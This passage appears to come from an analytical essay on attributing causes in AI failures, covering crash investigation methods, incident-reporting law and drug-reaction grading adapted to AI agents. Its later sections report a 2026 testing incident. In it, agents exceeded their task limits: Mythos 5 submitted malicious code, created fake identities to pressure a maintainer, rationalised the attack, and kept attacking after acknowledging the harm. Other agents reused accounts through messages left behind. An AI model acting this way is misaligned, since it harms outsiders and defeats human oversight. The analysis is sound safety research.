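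The choice of label seems to have had little effect on the remedies. NHTSA (2020), the federal road safety regulator, quotes a recommendation that it set requirements for anyone testing a developmental driving system, which would make little sense if the only problem were one distracted employee. The label probably mattered more to the public, because a headline writer with room for one cause would naturally use the one that the Board called probable.

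### Leveson's case against the root cause

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks investigators should stop looking for a root cause, because they tend to stop once they find one, usually an operator's mistake or a broken part. Her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. Every controller, whether a person, a program or a regulator, must enforce limits on whatever is below it and relies on feedback about what is happening there. An accident means that this control was inadequate, even if no part broke.

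CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is Nancy Leveson's method for applying her STAMP accident model to a particular loss. Investigators first collect the facts and define the hazard. They then draw the control structure and ask, for each controller, what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed reasonable at the time. Finally, they look for flaws that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication or pressure to hurry, and recommend changes.

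In the Tempe case, the driving system controlled the car, the operator supervised the driving system, Uber's managers supervised the operator, and Arizona supervised Uber. The operator got no alert early enough to help her. The managers had video of her but seldom looked at it, and the state asked Uber for little information. CAST would record all these gaps without ranking them. CAST also suits AI agents, which can do harm while every component works as designed. In the database case, the agent followed a valid request, the password worked, and the database executed an authorised command.

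A company with 30 findings can't fix everything at once. It would do better to choose repairs by how much future harm each would prevent and what it would cost than by how much each finding "caused" the accident. Leveson can accept this approach because it doesn't need a root cause. But it does need estimates of what would happen with and without each repair, and CAST doesn't supply them.

A more serious weakness is that some findings are hard to test. An investigator can check whether emergency braking would have stopped the car, but "inadequate safety culture" could be said of almost any company after a death, and hindsight makes it more tempting to say. It becomes a testable causal claim only when the report links it to something more specific, such as video that nobody watched, and states the alternative.

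### The causal words in AI law

Most people who have to state the cause of an AI failure for legal reasons will work for the company that built the system. The law requires them to report certain incidents, and they need to know how sure of the cause they must be before they report.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a "serious incident" is one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025, a system indirectly causes harm if, for example, it misreads a medical image and a doctor then makes a wrong diagnosis that harms the patient. The causal link therefore holds even when a human decision comes between the system's error and the harm.

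Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report once it has established a causal link "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The Act doesn't define "reasonable likelihood". The threshold is presumably lower than the "more probably than not" of civil courts, since the purpose is to alert a regulator, not to award damages. If so, a provider that put the probability at 40% could still have to report. The threshold is lower still when someone has died, because the provider must then report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship.

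Article 73 also bars the provider from altering the system, before telling the authorities, in a way "which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes of the incident". Retraining a model the day after a failure could make a replay impossible. The rule gives the provider a reason to keep a copy of the original model, but it doesn't give outsiders a right to run that copy.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice explains how they can meet it. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft that asked for the chain of events and a "root cause analysis", including the factors that contributed to the model's outputs. They point out that the EU had not explained how to do this analysis. The final code of July 2025 keeps the requirement and asks for the inputs used and any safeguards that failed. Despite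 its name, the analysis is closer to a list of contributing factors than to the single root cause that Leveson objects to.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, is narrower. Its "critical safety incidents" include loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury", and harm "resulting from" a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The law doesn't specify how certain the causal link must be. The developer's report has to explain why the incident qualifies, but doesn't have to analyse why it happened. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 started the reporting period when a developer learned "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a safety incident had occurred. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

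| Rule | Causal wording | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A causal link "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link" | 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | Little practical effect yet |
| EU duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Directly or indirectly" led to | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2 to 15 days | In force since August 2025 |
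| California, SB 53 | "Causing", "resulting from" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Close to California's | 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

Article 73 depends on the rules for high-risk systems. An amending law postponed those rules to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

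These thresholds mostly concern harm, so they can miss a failure that hurt nobody. For example, California's clause on loss of control wouldn't cover the attack on Hugging Face. On October 16, 2026, three American agencies tried to cover such failures with voluntary guidance. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, the guidance defines a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or an adversary. This definition is partly causal, because an investigator has to rule out a hidden instruction that someone planted in a file or web page before using the label.

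### Grades instead of percentages

Drug regulators also need to judge single cases without reliable percentages. If a patient develops a rash after taking a drug, the cause might be the drug, the disease or another medicine. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which manages the WHO's database of suspected drug reactions, use a scale of named grades. The table gives the four main grades, with a possible version for AI agents.

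| Grade | What the evidence about the drug must show | Comparable evidence about an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | The timing is plausible, and neither disease nor other drugs can explain the event. It eases on withdrawal, is a recognised type of reaction, and if necessary returns when the patient takes the drug again | Replays fail with the factor, stop failing without it and fail again when testers restore it, and the log excludes other causes |
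| Probable | The timing is reasonable, other explanations are unlikely, and the event eases on withdrawal | Removing the factor clearly lowers the failure rate, and the log makes other causes unlikely |
| Possible | The timing is reasonable, but disease or other drugs could also explain the event | The factor was present, but so were rivals, and nobody has run a replay |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a connection improbable, and there are other plausible explanations | The failure began before the factor, or happens as often without it |

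Two more categories cover cases where more data is still expected and cases where the information is too poor to judge. They would be useful for AI, since the public knows of many incidents only from a news story.

A suspected drug reaction moves from "possible" to "probable" if the patient gets better after stopping the drug and other explanations are unlikely. Doctors call stopping the drug dechallenge and giving it again rechallenge. A second reaction after rechallenge can raise the grade to "certain". OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update was a successful dechallenge for the update as a whole, so it would be fair to grade the claim that the update caused the flattery as "probable". The claim that any particular change within the update caused it would be only "possible".

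A single dechallenge is weaker evidence than it looks, because rashes often fade by themselves, just as agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt with nothing changed. The scale also handles paired causes badly. If two drugs were each enough to produce the rash, stopping only one would change nothing, and the scale would count this as evidence against that drug being a cause. Similarly, repairing only the faulty monitor would not have saved the database.

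A grade can also hide disagreement among raters. In *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Adverse Drug Reactions*, Naranjo and colleagues (1981) asked two physicians and four pharmacists to grade 63 suspected reactions using ordinary definitions of words like "probable" and "possible". Pairs of raters agreed on between 38% and 63% of cases. The same raters then regraded the cases with a questionnaire that gave points for each piece of evidence, such as whether the reaction returned when the drug was given again. Agreement rose to between 83% and 92%, although having already seen the cases may have helped a little. Agreement doesn't make the grades correct, but the questionnaire lets a reader look up what each grade required.

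### Frameworks and databases for AI incidents

For AI agents, Ezell and colleagues adapted ideas from aviation, where a standard scheme traces an accident from an unsafe act back to its preconditions, then to supervision and finally to the organisation. They distinguish factors in the system, in its context and in its handling of the task. These three categories are meant to suggest hypotheses, and Ezell and colleagues then consider what information could test each one. Records from the scaffold are relevant to system factors, details of a tool's version and state to contextual factors, and the model's written reasoning and actions to all three.

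They recommend that developers keep complete logs for a set period, and longer for agents that do risky work such as handling money. They also want a record of every change to the training, the scaffold and the settings, so that someone can reconstruct the failed run. This would have helped in most of the cases that companies have explained so far. Some business customers have agreements that require the provider to store nothing, which may make an investigation impossible.

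The framework's categories overlap. A flawed reward can belong to the system or to the task's definition, and Ezell and colleagues tell analysts to choose whichever category points to the more useful repair. That is sensible advice for an engineer studying one incident, but it is a problem for anyone counting causes across hundreds of incidents, because two careful people could classify the same failure differently. Ezell and colleagues report no test of how often analysts agree.

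The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collect cases from news articles, which seldom include logs or prompts. The AI Incident Database has a field for technical causes. For a Korean chatbot that insulted minorities, the field lists "distributional bias", which mostly describes the failure in technical terms rather than explaining it. Ezell and colleagues observe that better information might show whether the people who rated the chatbot's answers in training had received biased instructions.

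### The UK institute's report

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an account of its own failure that, unusually, includes the runs in which nothing went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security exercise in which seven models tried to find protected data in a simulated network. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

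Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 10 runs that went wrong were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5. The tenth was one of 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the 44 runs of the other five models went wrong. The failure rates were therefore 21% for Mythos 5, 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the rest.

If Mythos 5 is the suspected factor and GPT-5.6 Sol the alternative, the excess risk ratio is 1 − (1/35) ÷ (9/43), or 0.86. But because GPT-5.6 Sol had only one failed run, a conventional 95% interval extends from zero to about 0.98. Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the runs as independent, and they were not: one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Eurasia Review also warns against reading 10 out of 122 as a failure rate for ordinary products,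 because AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards.

AISI named several contributing factors. The agents were persistent and the task was hard, and a misconfigured prompt sometimes made the task appear to the agent to have no solution within the rules. The agents also had open internet access, there was no monitoring for this kind of behaviour, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. According to Out-Law News, the accompanying technical report listed five possible factors, including the disabled safeguards.

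No experiment is needed to show that internet access was necessary, since an agent without it couldn't have reached the project. The role of the misconfigured prompt is harder to judge. AISI says the prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because the behaviour also occurred in some runs where agents had what they needed to solve the task properly. So the misconfiguration wasn't necessary for every failure, but it could still have been necessary for most of the failures in which it was present. Readers can't tell, because the public summary doesn't give separate failure rates for correctly and incorrectly configured runs.

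AISI's August account relied on logs and judgement, and AISI (2026) later called it a first step towards understanding the causes. The experiments came in October, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers restarted the agent just before it submitted the malicious code. On long tasks the agent continues from a summary of its earlier work, so they could edit the summary and see what changed. They used a program without internet access to imitate the outside world.

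They first tested whether Mythos 5 attacked because it mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise. In replays, they gave the model up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. Once it had about four, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with all 16, it still attacked in every replay. On the drug scale, lack of this information would count as an "unlikely" cause of the model continuing its attack, because it continued either way.

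The evidence was stronger for the missing prohibition. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 edits, Mythos 5 attacked in only three of 25 replays. Because it had always attacked without that section, Tian and Pearl's two bounds meet at 0.88, with a 95% interval from about 0.70 to 0.96. So the lack of a ban was probably necessary for the attack in those replays. This supports the August report, though not conclusively. The ban came at the last moment, together with 16 facts that the original agent never had, so the result doesn't show what a rule at the start of the task would have done. Anthropic's result with its reminders has the same limitation.

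Mythos 5's reasoning is consistent with the suspicion that it was looking for excuses. For instance, it concluded that the project's maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and present their evidence as supporting that hypothesis, which is about as much as the evidence can show. In many other replays, the model attacked without mentioning harm, so it didn't always need an excuse, or at least not a written one.

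The results of the two October studies at first seem to conflict on whether Mythos 5 itself was the problem. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic found the model started the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the run, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Based on those rates, the probability that using Mythos 5 was necessary for the attack is at least 0.84. But in AISI's replays, six of the seven models tested frequently attacked even in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people.

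The different starting points probably explain much of the difference. Anthropic measured whether a model would begin the attack. AISI gave each model a summary in which the attack was already under way, so it measured whether the model would finish what Mythos 5 had begun. Anthropic's figure is more relevant to a developer choosing a model for new tasks, and AISI's to one whose agents take over unfinished work from other agents.
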